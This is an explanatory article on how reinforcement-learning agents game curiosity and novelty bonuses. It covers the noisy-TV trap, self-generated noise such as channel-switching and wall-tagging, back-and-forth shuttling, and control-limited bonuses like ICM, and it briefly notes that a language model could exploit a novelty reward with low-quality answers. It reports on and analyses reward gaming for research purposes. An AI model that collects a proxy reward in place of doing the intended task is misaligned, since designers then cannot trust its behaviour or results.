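# How agents exploit curiosity and novelty bonuses

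## What curiosity and novelty bonuses reward, and when an agent is exploiting one

Curiosity and novelty bonuses are extra rewards in reinforcement learning, where a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent computes the bonus itself when it meets something surprising or unfamiliar. Designers add the bonus so that the agent will explore when rewards for the task are rare. Researchers also call the bonus an intrinsic reward and the task reward an extrinsic reward. The bonus is only a stand-in for useful exploration, and agents sometimes collect it without exploring anything, for instance by staying in front of a source of random noise.

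### How reinforcement learning works, and where it stalls

At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Where a task has no fixed end, the sum includes a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

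G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its current policy. An episode is one run of the task from the start to a terminal state, such as the end of a game. These definitions follow Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021). *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, their paper, also explains that exploration matters because an agent learns from data it gathers itself and will make poor decisions if it visits only a small part of its environment.

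The task reward is what the environment gives an agent for doing what the designer wants. When that reward is sparse, learning stalls, because training can only strengthen behaviour that has already been rewarded. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) uses a typical example, a nine-room maze in the video game Doom. The agent receives +1 if it finds a vest and nothing otherwise, and the episode stops after 2,100 steps. The shortest route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps, so an agent that acts at random will rarely reach the vest. Until it does, every episode scores zero, and training has no basis for favouring one policy over another.

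A designer could instead reward every step towards the goal, but this can also cause unwanted behaviour. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot rewarded for being close to a coffee machine. The robot may get stuck in a dead end near the machine, or drive through a wall.

A bonus avoids the need to know where the goal is. The usual arrangement, in the form that Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, give it, trains the agent on a sum:

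r = task reward + β × bonus

Here β is the positive weight on the bonus, and a poor choice can leave the agent worse off than it would be with the task reward alone. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) point out in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that the task reward is a fixed function of the environment, whereas the bonus depends on what the agent has already experienced. The same room can earn the agent a large bonus on the first visit and almost none on the thousandth.

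### Three families of bonus

The oldest idea is to count visits. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, a common count-based bonus is

bonus = 1/√N(s)

so that the first visit is worth 1 and the hundredth 0.1. In small environments this bonus comes with a mathematical guarantee on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. In large ones it breaks down, because an agent that sees the world as images almost never sees the same image twice and every count stays near zero.

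Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, got round this with pseudo-counts. They train a density model, which assigns a probability to each observation on the basis of those before it. Let ρ be the probability of an image just before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability just after. If the model were a plain tally, ρ would equal N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would equal (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1), where N̂ is the number of times the image has appeared and n̂ the number of observations in all. Solving the two equations for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

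N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model gives an image a probability of 0.02. If one more viewing raises this to 0.03, the pseudo-count is just under 2, and the image is still new. If the viewing raises it only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. Seeing one image also raises the probability of similar images, so an image can have a positive pseudo-count before the agent has ever seen it.

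In a test on the Atari game Freeway, the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true visit counts, but they ranked frequent and rare events correctly. That was accurate enough to help in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where rewards are so rare that most earlier agents scored close to zero. After training with the bonus for 50 million frames, an agent consistently got through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

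Another family rewards surprise. The agent learns a forward model, which predicts the next observation from the current one and the action, and the bonus is the size of the error:

bonus = ‖f(φ(sₜ), aₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

In this formula, f is the forward model, aₜ is the action at time t, and φ is a function that turns an observation into a shorter list of numbers, its features. Pathak and colleagues argue against skipping φ and predicting raw pixels, because an agent watching leaves move in a breeze would keep making errors about the position of every leaf and keep earning a bonus for something of no consequence to it. They instead use inverse-dynamics features, which a network learns by taking two successive observations and predicting which action led from the first to the second. Because the leaves don't help predict the action, this training doesn't push the network to encode them.

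The newest of the three is random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. It makes no attempt to predict the future. One network, g, starts with random weights and never changes, and a second network, ĝ, trains to reproduce its output on the observations that the agent collects. The bonus is the remaining error on the current observation:

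bonus = ‖ĝ(s) − g(s)‖²

Networks make smaller errors on inputs like those in their training data, so a large error in predicting g's output suggests an unfamiliar observation, even though that output means nothing in itself. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained ĝ on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit they included, the smaller the error on new ones. The signal depends on how g is initialised, and it fades as ĝ learns to generalise, as *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out.

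### Two reasons for a wrong prediction

Someone new to a town can't predict exactly when the bus will come, partly because they don't know the timetable and partly because traffic makes the bus early some days and late on others. They can learn the timetable in a week or two at the stop, but the variation from traffic will remain however long they keep notes. Uncertainty about the timetable is epistemic, which means it comes from ignorance and more data can reduce it, while uncertainty from traffic is aleatoric, which means no amount of data removes it. If someone were paid for every minute of error in their forecasts, traffic would keep them earning money at that stop ten years later.

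A prediction-error bonus has the same defect, because the error contains both parts and the agent receives only the total. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little training data, randomness in the thing predicted, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and a training process that fails to find the best fit. Only the lack of data is a reason to explore. RND avoids the randomness and the lack of capacity, since g always gives the same output for the same input and ĝ can be the same kind of network.

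Plain counts don't prevent this either, because each frame of television static is a new image with a count of zero. An agent that settles in front of such a screen gives the noisy-TV problem its name. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) note in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a bonus that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty may not shrink as the agent gets to know its surroundings, and that a bonus that persists may pull the final policy away from the best one for the task.

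### What counts as exploiting a bonus

The designer adds a bonus to obtain informative experience, meaning experience that shows the agent how its environment works or brings it closer to task rewards it has not yet found. The learning system computes a proxy that usually accompanies such experience, such as a low visit count or a large prediction error. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which includes the bonus whether or not the experience is informative. So if the agent comes across behaviour during training that yields a large bonus and little information, the policy will tend to move towards it. An agent is exploiting a bonus when it collects the bonus through behaviour that does not serve the exploration for which the designer added it. The agent can do this without any notion of what the designer wanted.

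Hand-written rewards go wrong in the same way. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, cite a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate, and a simulated bicycle that earned reward for moving towards a goal and rode in small circles near it. They treat bonuses as a further case, because adding any second reward can change which policies are optimal, and an agent may then maximise the added reward at the expense of the task. But the soccer robot's reward for a touch never fell, whereas a novelty bonus normally runs out as the agent gets used to things. To exploit a novelty bonus for long, an agent needs a lasting source of it, such as noise, novelty that it can keep producing by its own actions, or an error in the estimate of what is familiar.

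Exploitation is easy to confuse with two more ordinary failures. In the first, the agent never finds the bonus. A bonus cannot draw an agent towards a state it has never reached, and the first visit usually depends on random actions. In the second, the agent finds the bonus and explores as intended, but this brings no benefit, because the new places contain no task reward or because simpler methods would have reached them anyway.

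Ali Taïga and colleagues found a good deal of this last kind. They added several bonuses to the same learning algorithm and trained each agent on 200 million frames of Atari play. The bonuses helped on Montezuma's Revenge, where the researchers had tuned them. On five of the six games that the field regards as hard to explore, the bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy exploration, which picks the best-known action most of the time and a random one otherwise. (The comparison was a little unfair to RND, since it left out other techniques from the original paper that had contributed to its scores.) A low score is therefore weak evidence that an agent is exploiting a bonus. Detecting exploitation requires checking where the agent spends its time and whether it keeps receiving the bonus while learning nothing new.

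Detachment can look like exploitation too, since the agent ends up wandering around places it already knows. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), who named the problem in *Go-Explore*, describe an agent that starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, using up the bonus along the way. Then a few random actions take it into the east maze, where plenty of bonus remains, and it explores that one to the end. By now the network has probably lost the behaviour that led into the west maze, and no bonus remains along the path to lead the agent back, so it can't reach the unexplored half, where the bonus is still unclaimed.

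This agent is missing out on bonus that the designer would be glad for it to collect, and the fault lies in the learning process, so it is not gaming its reward. It helps to ask what a more capable learner would do with the same bonus. In front of a noisy screen, it would settle down sooner and stay longer. Between the two mazes, it would go back west. By this test, derailment, where random exploratory actions knock an agent off the long and exact route back to a promising state, is a learning failure like detachment. An agent that exploits errors in a novelty estimate is gaming its reward, like the agent at the noisy screen, because it collects the bonus as the system computes it. Better memory or optimisation can cure detachment, but will tend to make gaming worse unless someone also changes the bonus.

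### Why researchers use bonuses at all

Bonuses can still work surprisingly well without any task reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. During training, the agents received no score and no signal that an episode had ended. The researchers looked at the game scores only afterwards, to see what the agents had learned.

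Agents that used inverse-dynamics features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. Agents that used random features, which come from an untrained network, did so in 70%. For most of the training run, the shares were slightly lower, at about 71% and 67%. Outscoring random play is a low standard, so these figures do not show that the agents played well, although in some games they came close to agents trained on the score. In Super Mario Bros., with a much larger training set-up, an agent discovered 11 levels. The bonus also helped agents find a task reward, which is what designers usually want from it. In a three-dimensional maze with a single reward at the far end, agents with only the task reward did not find the goal in any trial, while agents that also received the bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

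In Breakout, an agent can raise its score without being rewarded for it. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and each brick is worth points. As the agent hits more bricks, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and predicts easily. An agent that maximises prediction error therefore keeps the ball in play and scores points as a by-product.

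Burda and colleagues suggest that this holds for many games because designers place new sights and difficulties along the path to success, so a player who looks for novelty also makes progress. They did not test this explanation, which would require environments that nobody had arranged for a player's benefit, but it fits the exceptions. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents matched random play or did worse. Burda and colleagues attribute such failures to inefficient exploration or to a score that has little to do with exploring. In Pong, the episodes grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximising the number of times the ball bounced. The agent learned to control the paddle but not to win, so whether it was exploiting the bonus depends on what the bonus was for.

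If the explanation is right, much of the success comes from how the games are designed, and the same bonus will probably work less well in environments nobody designed. Atari games also contain little of the randomness that causes trouble for prediction error. Burda and colleagues saw no agent get caught by it in their game experiments, and had to build their own environment to show that it could happen.

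## Noise that can never be predicted: the noisy-TV problem

An agent can't learn to predict random events, such as the traffic at the bus stop, so it keeps receiving a bonus for observing them. Whether it comes to prefer noise to exploring depends on the size of that bonus.

### The error that remains

Take a forward model that predicts a single number, such as the brightness of one pixel. Let p be the prediction, y the value that follows, and m the average of y over all the occasions when the agent takes this action in this state. The expected squared error is

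E[(y − p)²] = E[(y − m)²] + (m − p)²

This follows from writing y − p as (y − m) + (m − p) and squaring it. The cross term drops out because y − m averages to zero. The (m − p)² term is the model's error, which data can shrink by bringing p closer to m. The average of (y − m)² is the variance of the outcome, which does not depend on the model. Even if a perfect model predicts m exactly, the agent still collects a bonus equal, on average, to that variance.

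*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) divides prediction error into three parts, drawing on research on active learning, where a program chooses its own training examples. One part is noise. Another is bias, the error that would remain on average across many possible training sets. The third comes from the particular data the model has seen. A curious agent should look for places where the third part is large, because experience will reduce it. But the agent observes only the total error, which can also be large because of noise or bias.

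Some bonuses use surprisal instead of squared error. Surprisal is −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Its average also has two parts:

average surprisal = H + D

H is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and D is the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. With a perfect model, D is zero and only H remains. For a fair coin, H is log 2, or about 0.69. According to the large-scale study by Burda and colleagues, the agent will then seek out the transitions with the highest entropy.

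Suppose an agent's curiosity bonus equals its squared prediction error, and a pixel shows 0 or 1 with equal chance. The best prediction is 0.5, so the bonus for watching the pixel stays at 0.25 however often the agent watches it. Suppose the agent can also visit a corridor that its model learns steadily, with a squared error of 0.9ⁿ after n visits. The corridor's bonus starts at 1, four times the pixel's, but falls to 0.229 after 14 visits, and from then on the agent earns more by watching the pixel. The pixel yields a total bonus of 10 every 40 steps, which is the most the corridor can yield over any number of visits.

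The bonus for a new corridor would start at 1 again. If each visit takes one step, the first 14 visits would earn the agent about 4.2 more than it would get from the pixel in the same time. But the agent loses 0.25 in bonus for each step it takes through familiar territory. Leaving discounting aside, if the new corridor is more than eight steps away, the agent would lose more on the walk there and back than it would gain from the visits. So noise can keep an agent in place even when there is plenty left to explore.

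More noise makes the pull stronger. A pixel with a variance of 0.01 would overtake the corridor only after 44 visits instead of 14, whereas a screen of 64 by 64 coin-flip pixels would yield 1,024 per step if the bonus sums the error over pixels. The noise must also come from a local source, such as a television in one room, to trap the agent. A camera that adds the same amount of noise to every picture raises the bonus equally everywhere, so the agent has no reason to prefer one place to another.

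### A test with handwritten digits

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested how a plain prediction-error bonus responds to noise, without using an agent. They adapted the test from one that Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta introduced in 2019. It is called noisy MNIST because it uses pictures of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. A network sees a 0 or a 1 and has to predict the next picture. After a 0, the same picture always appears again. After a 1, the next picture is a random digit from 2 to 9. A bonus that distinguishes noise from what the network has yet to learn should end up the same for both kinds of pair.

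When the bonus was the plain squared error, the network learned to copy the zeros but could not reduce its error on the pictures that followed a 1, so these kept earning a much larger bonus. Its best possible prediction was the average of all the pictures that might come next, a grey blur of eight digits, and the remaining error was the variance of the pictures around that average. The test picked zeros and ones at random, so less training on the ones does not explain the difference.

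The network had a direct connection from its input to its output, which makes copying easy, so the test compares something trivial to learn with something impossible to learn. Most environments also contain much that is learnable but difficult, which the test leaves out.

### Where the idea comes from

The noisy-TV problem is almost as old as the curiosity bonus. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber (1991) proposed rewarding a controller whenever its world model made a wrong prediction. As the model improved, the reward for familiar situations would fall, and the controller would turn to parts of the environment that the model could not yet predict.

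Schmidhuber's second 1991 paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, identified the flaw in rewarding prediction error. In an environment with randomness, the controller will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable and keep receiving reward even though the model cannot improve. He proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead.

Schmidhuber's later *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes an agent sitting in front of a screen full of white noise, where the data are unpredictable, impossible to compress and of no interest. Later papers tend to cite the two 2018 papers by Burda and colleagues for the name "noisy TV", but the large-scale study already calls it a common thought experiment, so the name is probably somewhat older. In their paper on RND, Burda and colleagues note that a coin flip would attract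 the agent too.

### Apparent noise in a predictable world

Schmidhuber also raised the related difficulty that some parts of an environment follow rules that are hard to learn. Burda and colleagues go further in the large-scale study, arguing that the same problem can occur even when transitions have no randomness, if the learning algorithm is poor, the model is too simple, or the agent sees only part of the state (partial observability).

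Suppose pixels A and B vary independently, and a third pixel, C, lights up in the next frame exactly when A and B differ. A and B fully determine C, but a model that can only add up weighted inputs can't learn the rule, because neither pixel predicts C on its own. Its best prediction is 0.5, and its error stays at 0.25, as with the coin-flip pixel. A more flexible network could learn the rule, but its error will stay at 0.25 if training stalls too early. If B is out of view, no model using only the agent's observations can do better than predicting 0.5.

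Unlike errors from true noise, these errors would shrink with a better model, better training or a view of pixel B, and the agent would then move on.

Le, Do and colleagues (2024) call such errors "fake surprise" in *Beyond Surprise* and give examples that involve RND. They attribute a high average bonus in a dark room in Montezuma's Revenge to the difficulty of predicting how the player's character and a spider move. They also trained agents without task reward in 3D rooms with no added noise. In the easy version, which had one room and three objects to pick up, RND agents collected less task reward than agents that acted at random.

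RND's target depends only on the image the agent currently sees, so the network has all the information it needs to predict the target. Le and colleagues attribute the high bonus to a lack of information for making good predictions, which would make sense for a forward model but not for RND. Something else, perhaps the wide variety of views, probably kept the bonus high.

### Which bonuses are vulnerable

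A count-based bonus involves no prediction, so the coin-flip pixel won't keep an agent watching for long. There are only two images, and after 200 viewings each has a count of about 100 and a bonus of 0.1. But the agent can get stuck when there are more images than it can get through. Ten random pixels make 1,024 images, and the agent needs about 100,000 viewings to bring the bonus down to 0.1. A hundred random pixels make more than 10³⁰ images, so in practice none will ever repeat, and the agent earns the full bonus of 1 on every frame.

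Mavor-Parker and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which agents with count-based bonuses reliably avoided noisy TVs. Those experiments used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, so the results may have little bearing on camera images. Pseudo-counts could do better or worse than plain counts, depending on how the density model generalises. If the model treats all frames of static as similar, a new one can have a high pseudo-count once the agent has seen enough others.

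Comparing each observation with others from the same episode is not a reliable defence either. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) repeated the noisy-MNIST test with a bonus based on how much an observation differs from earlier ones. The bonus stayed higher for the random pairs throughout.

Burda and colleagues claim that RND, with its fixed target, "obviates" the problem of randomness. They are right about the coin-flip pixel, because the trained network has only two images to learn before the bonus disappears. If the static never repeats, the network has to imitate the target on images it has never seen, and the bonus falls only as far as the network generalises. The network can learn the target function, so the agent's attraction to the static should weaken with enough data, but this may take longer than the training run.

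Le and colleagues tested RND in a 3D maze where the agent carries a television that it can watch at any time. Each time, it sees a new image of white noise. When they compared the bonus at seven moments in an episode, it was highest for the white noise, higher than for plain walls or even the red box that the agent was meant to find. Agents with no bonus earned an average task reward of about 0.85 out of a possible 1, and agents with RND did worse. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found RND vulnerable in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, after they added an action that replaced the game screen with photographs. They suggest that agents with RND escape when the source of noise has few different images and get trapped when it has many.

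A third result is weaker evidence of the same effect. Hou and colleagues used MountainCar, a simple control task in which the state is a car's position and speed, and added an action that replaced the observation with random numbers. With this action available, the share of the state space that RND agents visited fell from 45.5% to 28.0%. There were only five runs, with standard deviations of 14.5 and 10.1 percentage points. The action also froze the car, so using it left less time for exploring, whether or not the noise attracted the agent.

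### How often it happens

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers added the noise themselves. Burda and colleagues, whose agents never got trapped in ordinary games, encountered some by accident. In a version of Pong where curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that the game emulator reached a limit, began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to actions. Burda and colleagues report that this made the policy break down, so the episode doesn't show whether the agents would have learned to seek out the colours.

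Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a natural trap in the Atari game Bank Heist when they looked at published videos of curious agents playing it. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and can drop dynamite to destroy police cars. Each time the car enters or leaves a maze, the banks reappear in random places. An agent trained only on prediction error, with inverse-dynamics features, endlessly entered and left mazes while dropping dynamite, because its model could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode.

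This behaviour raised the agent's score, since a bank sometimes reappeared on top of the car. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the share of the maze the car covered fell sharply as the score rose. Researchers who judge curious agents by their game scores, as those in the large-scale study mostly did, would count this as a success. The trap may therefore be more common in ordinary games than the lack of reports suggests, though this evidence comes from only one game.

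Outside games, local sources of noise such as moving leaves, running water and crowded streets are common. How often they trap an agent will depend on how much else there is to learn nearby and on whether the agent can set off the noise itself. Hou and colleagues tested their own method against six existing bonuses in a 3D maze of three rooms, with either a passive or a controllable source of noise. Agents with the existing bonuses visited fewer places when the middle room had a wall of flickering pixels, and fewer still when they had an action that brought up random photographs.

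## Novelty that the agent produces by its own actions

A screen that flickers by itself can trap an agent only if the agent comes near it. Other noise appears whenever the agent takes a certain action, such as pressing a button that switches a television to a random channel. This is called action-dependent noise. In the maze of Hou and colleagues, an action that brought up photographs did more damage than the flickering wall, but the two also showed different images, which may have contributed to the difference.

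### Why controllable noise is worse

Noise in a fixed place attracts an agent less when it is far away, because the agent discounts future bonuses. The coin-flip pixel gives an average bonus of 0.25 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99, watching it forever is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25 to an agent already in front of it. To an agent 100 steps away, with no bonus on the way, it is worth 25 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 9. If the agent carries the pixel and can flip it at any step, the value is 25 everywhere, so in every room exploration must offer a return above 25 to be the better choice.

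The agent also learns to press a remote control sooner than it learns to walk to a distant screen. The press yields a bonus one step later, whereas training has to connect the distant screen's bonus with a long series of moves. An untrained agent that chooses among five actions with equal probability will press the button about once every five steps, so training has plenty of examples from the start.

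Inverse-dynamics features are a common defence against noise because they tend to leave out whatever the agent cannot influence. This defence fails when the agent's own action changes the picture on a screen, because the new picture helps to predict which button the agent pressed.

In one respect, portable noise does less harm than the fixed pixel. The agent doesn't have to walk back to it after visiting a new corridor, so the maximum distance at which a corridor is worth visiting rises from eight steps to 16. But the agent has to know that the corridor exists, and an agent that starts pressing the button in the first room may never find out.

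### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in the three-dimensional maze where curiosity had helped agents find a distant goal. The maze has nine rooms, and the agent starts in the one farthest from the goal. It receives +1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. It can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The researchers put a TV in the maze and gave the agent another action, which switched the TV to a random channel. They trained agents on the task reward plus a prediction-error bonus, using either inverse-dynamics features or random features, each with and without the TV.

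Agents with either kind of feature did well without the TV, but adding it drastically slowed their learning. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when training ran long enough.

Later accounts sometimes leave out the recovery. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) write that the agent learned to switch channels forever instead of moving. The published curves show only task reward, not time spent at the TV, so they are only indirect evidence that the TV attracted the agent at all. The TV also gave the agent an extra action that never helps it reach the goal, which would slow learning by itself, though probably not drastically.

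The task reward is the most likely reason for the recoveries. An agent that still takes some random actions will sometimes wander away from the TV. If it happens to reach the goal a few times, the constant reward of +1 can compete with the bonus from the screen during training. In a maze with no task reward, nothing would compete with the bonus.

Tests in MiniGrid gave similar results. In *RIDE*, Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) used a ball that changed to a random colour whenever the agent chose a particular action, and agents with a prediction-error bonus performed worse. Mavor-Parker and colleagues cite this work for the resistance of count-based agents, but those agents also needed more training when the ball was there. Raileanu and Rocktäschel suggest that each new colour made a familiar scene count as a rare one.

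### Agents that procrastinate

In *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, a post on Google's AI blog, Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) compare such behaviour to procrastination. In their example, an agent searching a maze for a valuable object finds a TV with a remote control. The TV has a limited number of channels, each with its own show, and every press selects one at random. The agent can learn all the shows and still be unable to predict which comes next. With ten equally likely channels, a perfect model gives each a probability of 0.1, so every press yields a surprisal of log 10, or about 2.3, however long the agent has been watching.

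Savinov and Lillicrap also describe an unintended trap in DMLab, a collection of three-dimensional mazes. The agent has a laser-like gadget that doesn't help it find a goal, but agents trained with prediction error on inverse-dynamics features spent their time tagging walls with it. Savinov and Lillicrap think a model could in principle predict the result of a shot, but that this apparently takes more knowledge of physics than a standard agent has. If so, the results only looked random, and a better model would eventually have learned to predict them, which would have ended the bonus.

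In the paper behind the post, Savinov and colleagues generated new mazes with new wall textures for every episode, and the agents learned to fire until they ran out of ammunition. In a version without task reward, the researchers scored how much of the maze an agent covered. Agents with the bonus scored 72, while agents without it scored 191 by moving more or less at random, since they had nothing to learn from. During training, the curious agents' coverage first rose and then fell as they gave up exploring for easier ways to collect the bonus, which is strong evidence of exploitation.

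Firing explains little of the shortfall in coverage. When Savinov and colleagues removed the firing action, the curious agents scored 87 for coverage and the agents without a bonus scored 217. The curious agents therefore covered about 40% as much ground, compared with 38% before. Videos showed the curious agents lingering near walls with varied textures. Savinov and colleagues suggest that a small movement changes the view most when the agent is close to a wall, which makes the next image hard to predict. So the agents could still produce surprising images by moving.

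The bonus did less harm when the maze contained goals worth 10 points each. On the standard task, the curious agents scored 23.8 and the agents without a bonus scored 27.0. In mazes with doors, where goals were harder to reach, both groups scored poorly, but the curious agents did better (2.7 against 1.5). An agent can evidently waste much of its time on a bonus and still find more task reward than an agent without one.

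### When the agent learns a skill instead

Novelty that an agent produces itself isn't always a distraction. Burda and colleagues also trained an agent on curiosity alone in a simulated juggling task with one paddle and two balls. Hitting a ball, like changing the channel, produces events that are hard to predict. The agent learned to intercept the balls and strike them when they came within reach, and the number of bounces rose.

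Pressing a button and juggling balls differ in what the agent must learn to keep earning the bonus. Pressing a button takes no practice, and repeating it teaches the agent nothing it could use elsewhere, whereas keeping two balls in the air requires the agent to learn how they move and how to place the paddle. A designer who wants the agent to master its surroundings should therefore welcome the juggling, even if part of the bonus comes from chaotic bounces that the model will never predict well.

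By this standard, the two curious Pong players from the previous section were learning a skill for most of their training. They shared the first layers of one network and had separate outputs for the two paddles. Because the same system played both sides, the score did not measure their skill, so Burda and colleagues measured the length of the episodes, which grew as the players learned to return the ball. Eventually the rallies became long enough to set off the emulator's random colours, which the players could not control. The colours were an accidental result of this practice, and there is no sign that the players had extended their rallies to trigger them.

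Wall tagging, by contrast, exploits the bonus, because the agents were supposed to search a maze and kept firing while their coverage fell. The first shots might teach an agent what its gadget does, which would be useful in a game that required it. The driver in Bank Heist was also exploiting its bonus, since its coverage fell even as its score rose.

A language model can produce novelty directly by writing an answer to which it assigns a low probability. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) reward a model for such answers to mathematics problems, but warn that without limits it might learn to write improbable answers of low quality. They therefore cap the bonus at a fraction of the task reward and reduce its weight during training. Without that reduction, the average score was 48.2, the same as with no bonus; with the best schedule for reducing the weight, it was 50.6.

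### Dithering as random action

Researchers usually use "dithering" to describe a kind of random exploration, not an agent that fails to get anywhere. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) defines it as choosing the action that currently looks best and randomly disturbing that choice. Examples include the ε-greedy rule and Boltzmann exploration, which picks actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values.

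Exploring by random moves can take exponentially many episodes. In one example, an agent starts at the top left of a grid of N by N cells and moves down one row at each step, going left or right as it does so. A chest at the bottom right holds either treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, and the agent can only find out which by going right N times in a row. Each move to the right along this route carries a penalty of 0.01/N. An agent that picks its moves by coin flips succeeds in an episode with probability (1/2)ᴺ, so it needs 2ᴺ episodes on average, or about 10¹⁵ for N = 50. An agent that goes right whenever it knows how needs at most N episodes.

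Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, argue that ε-greedy explores poorly because its random steps lack persistence and often undo one another. They made the agent repeat each random action for a random length of time, which improved exploration in a large set of environments. Repeating actions would not help in Osband and colleagues' grid with the chest, where which of the two actions moves the agent right varies from cell to cell.

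Random dithering involves no bonus, so the agent isn't exploiting one. Designers add bonuses partly to overcome this dithering, by giving the agent a reason to keep going in one direction. But some bonuses teach the agent to go back and forth instead.

### Shuttling between two states

Suppose the agent earns a bonus for changing what it observes, equal to the distance between the features of the old state and the new one:

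bonus = ‖φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)‖

Suppose the bonus at each step equals the size of the change in the features, and that entering a new cell changes them by 1 while opening a door changes them by 5. The agent receives 5 for opening the door and another 5 for closing it, because the bonus counts the size of a change even when it reverses the previous one. Everything is then as it was before the door was opened, including the bonus for opening it, so if opening the door was the best action the first time, it is the best action again. After 100 steps, the agent has collected 500 at the door, while walking through 100 new cells would have yielded 100.

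This requires no randomness and happens even with a perfect forward model, because the formula has no term for what the agent already knows. The other bonuses should stop this shuttling. A count-based bonus of 1/√N falls to 0.14 after 50 visits to each of the two states, and a forward model soon learns what the door does. But this only works if the counts or the model are updated often enough. If a novelty model trains once every 100 steps, an agent can look at a strange object, look away and look back about 50 times before the bonus starts to fall.

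A bonus that compares episodes can reward the agent for staying put. *Rewarding Episodic Visitation Discrepancy for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts from a bonus that grows with the distance in feature space from a state to its near neighbours in another episode, divided by the distance to its near neighbours in the same episode. An agent that stays in a small area shrinks the second distance, which raises the bonus. If the bonus is the square root of the ratio, packing the states a hundred times closer together multiplies it by ten. The paper identifies this problem in the formula and corrects it by lowering the bonus when the states of an episode lie close together.

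Raileanu and Rocktäschel observed shuttling in trained agents. Their method, RIDE, rewards changes in the features but divides the bonus by the square root of the number of visits to the new state in the current episode. To test whether the division mattered, they removed it and trained agents in MiniGrid mazes of 12 rooms. Without it, agents never visited more than about 10 different states per episode on average, and after training they went back and forth between two states. With the division, the average rose during training to about 100, and the agent passed through each state once on its way to the goal.

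The learning algorithm included entropy regularisation, which favours policies that keep their choices varied. This randomness sometimes let agents without the division leave the two states they were cycling between, and if they then came across task reward, they solved the easier mazes. When the researchers removed the entropy term as well, the agents settled on a poor policy or failed completely. In the hardest maze, where chance almost never leads to a task reward, the entropy term was not enough.

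## Bonuses limited to what the agent can control

Static on a screen can keep an agent watching only if the static affects the bonus. Several methods therefore limit the bonus to things the agent can influence or that influence it, on the premise that curiosity about anything else is of no use to the agent.

### Two ways for something to matter

Pathak and colleagues sort the things that can change an agent's observations into three groups. The first is things the agent controls. The second is things it can't control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by someone else. The third is things it can't control and that don't affect it, such as leaves moving in the wind. They think good features for a curiosity bonus would capture the first two groups and leave out the third.

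A filter that tests only for control can discard things that matter to an agent's task and keep things that don't. A delivery robot can't control the ice that could make it fall or the cars on the road it has to cross, so the filter would discard both. It would also discard a screen across the street that the robot can't control and that has no effect on its work. If someone gave the robot a remote control for the screen, the filter would keep the screen, though the picture would still be irrelevant to the robot's work.

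### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) is the prediction-error bonus that Pathak and colleagues built on inverse-dynamics features. It has three parts. An encoder turns each observation into features. In their experiments, each observation was four successive greyscale frames of 42 by 42 pixels, which the encoder reduced to 288 numbers. An inverse model takes the features from before and after a step and gives a probability for each action the agent could have taken. Training adjusts the encoder and the inverse model together to raise the probability of the action the agent took. The forward model predicts the next observation's features, and the bonus is its squared error times a scaling constant.

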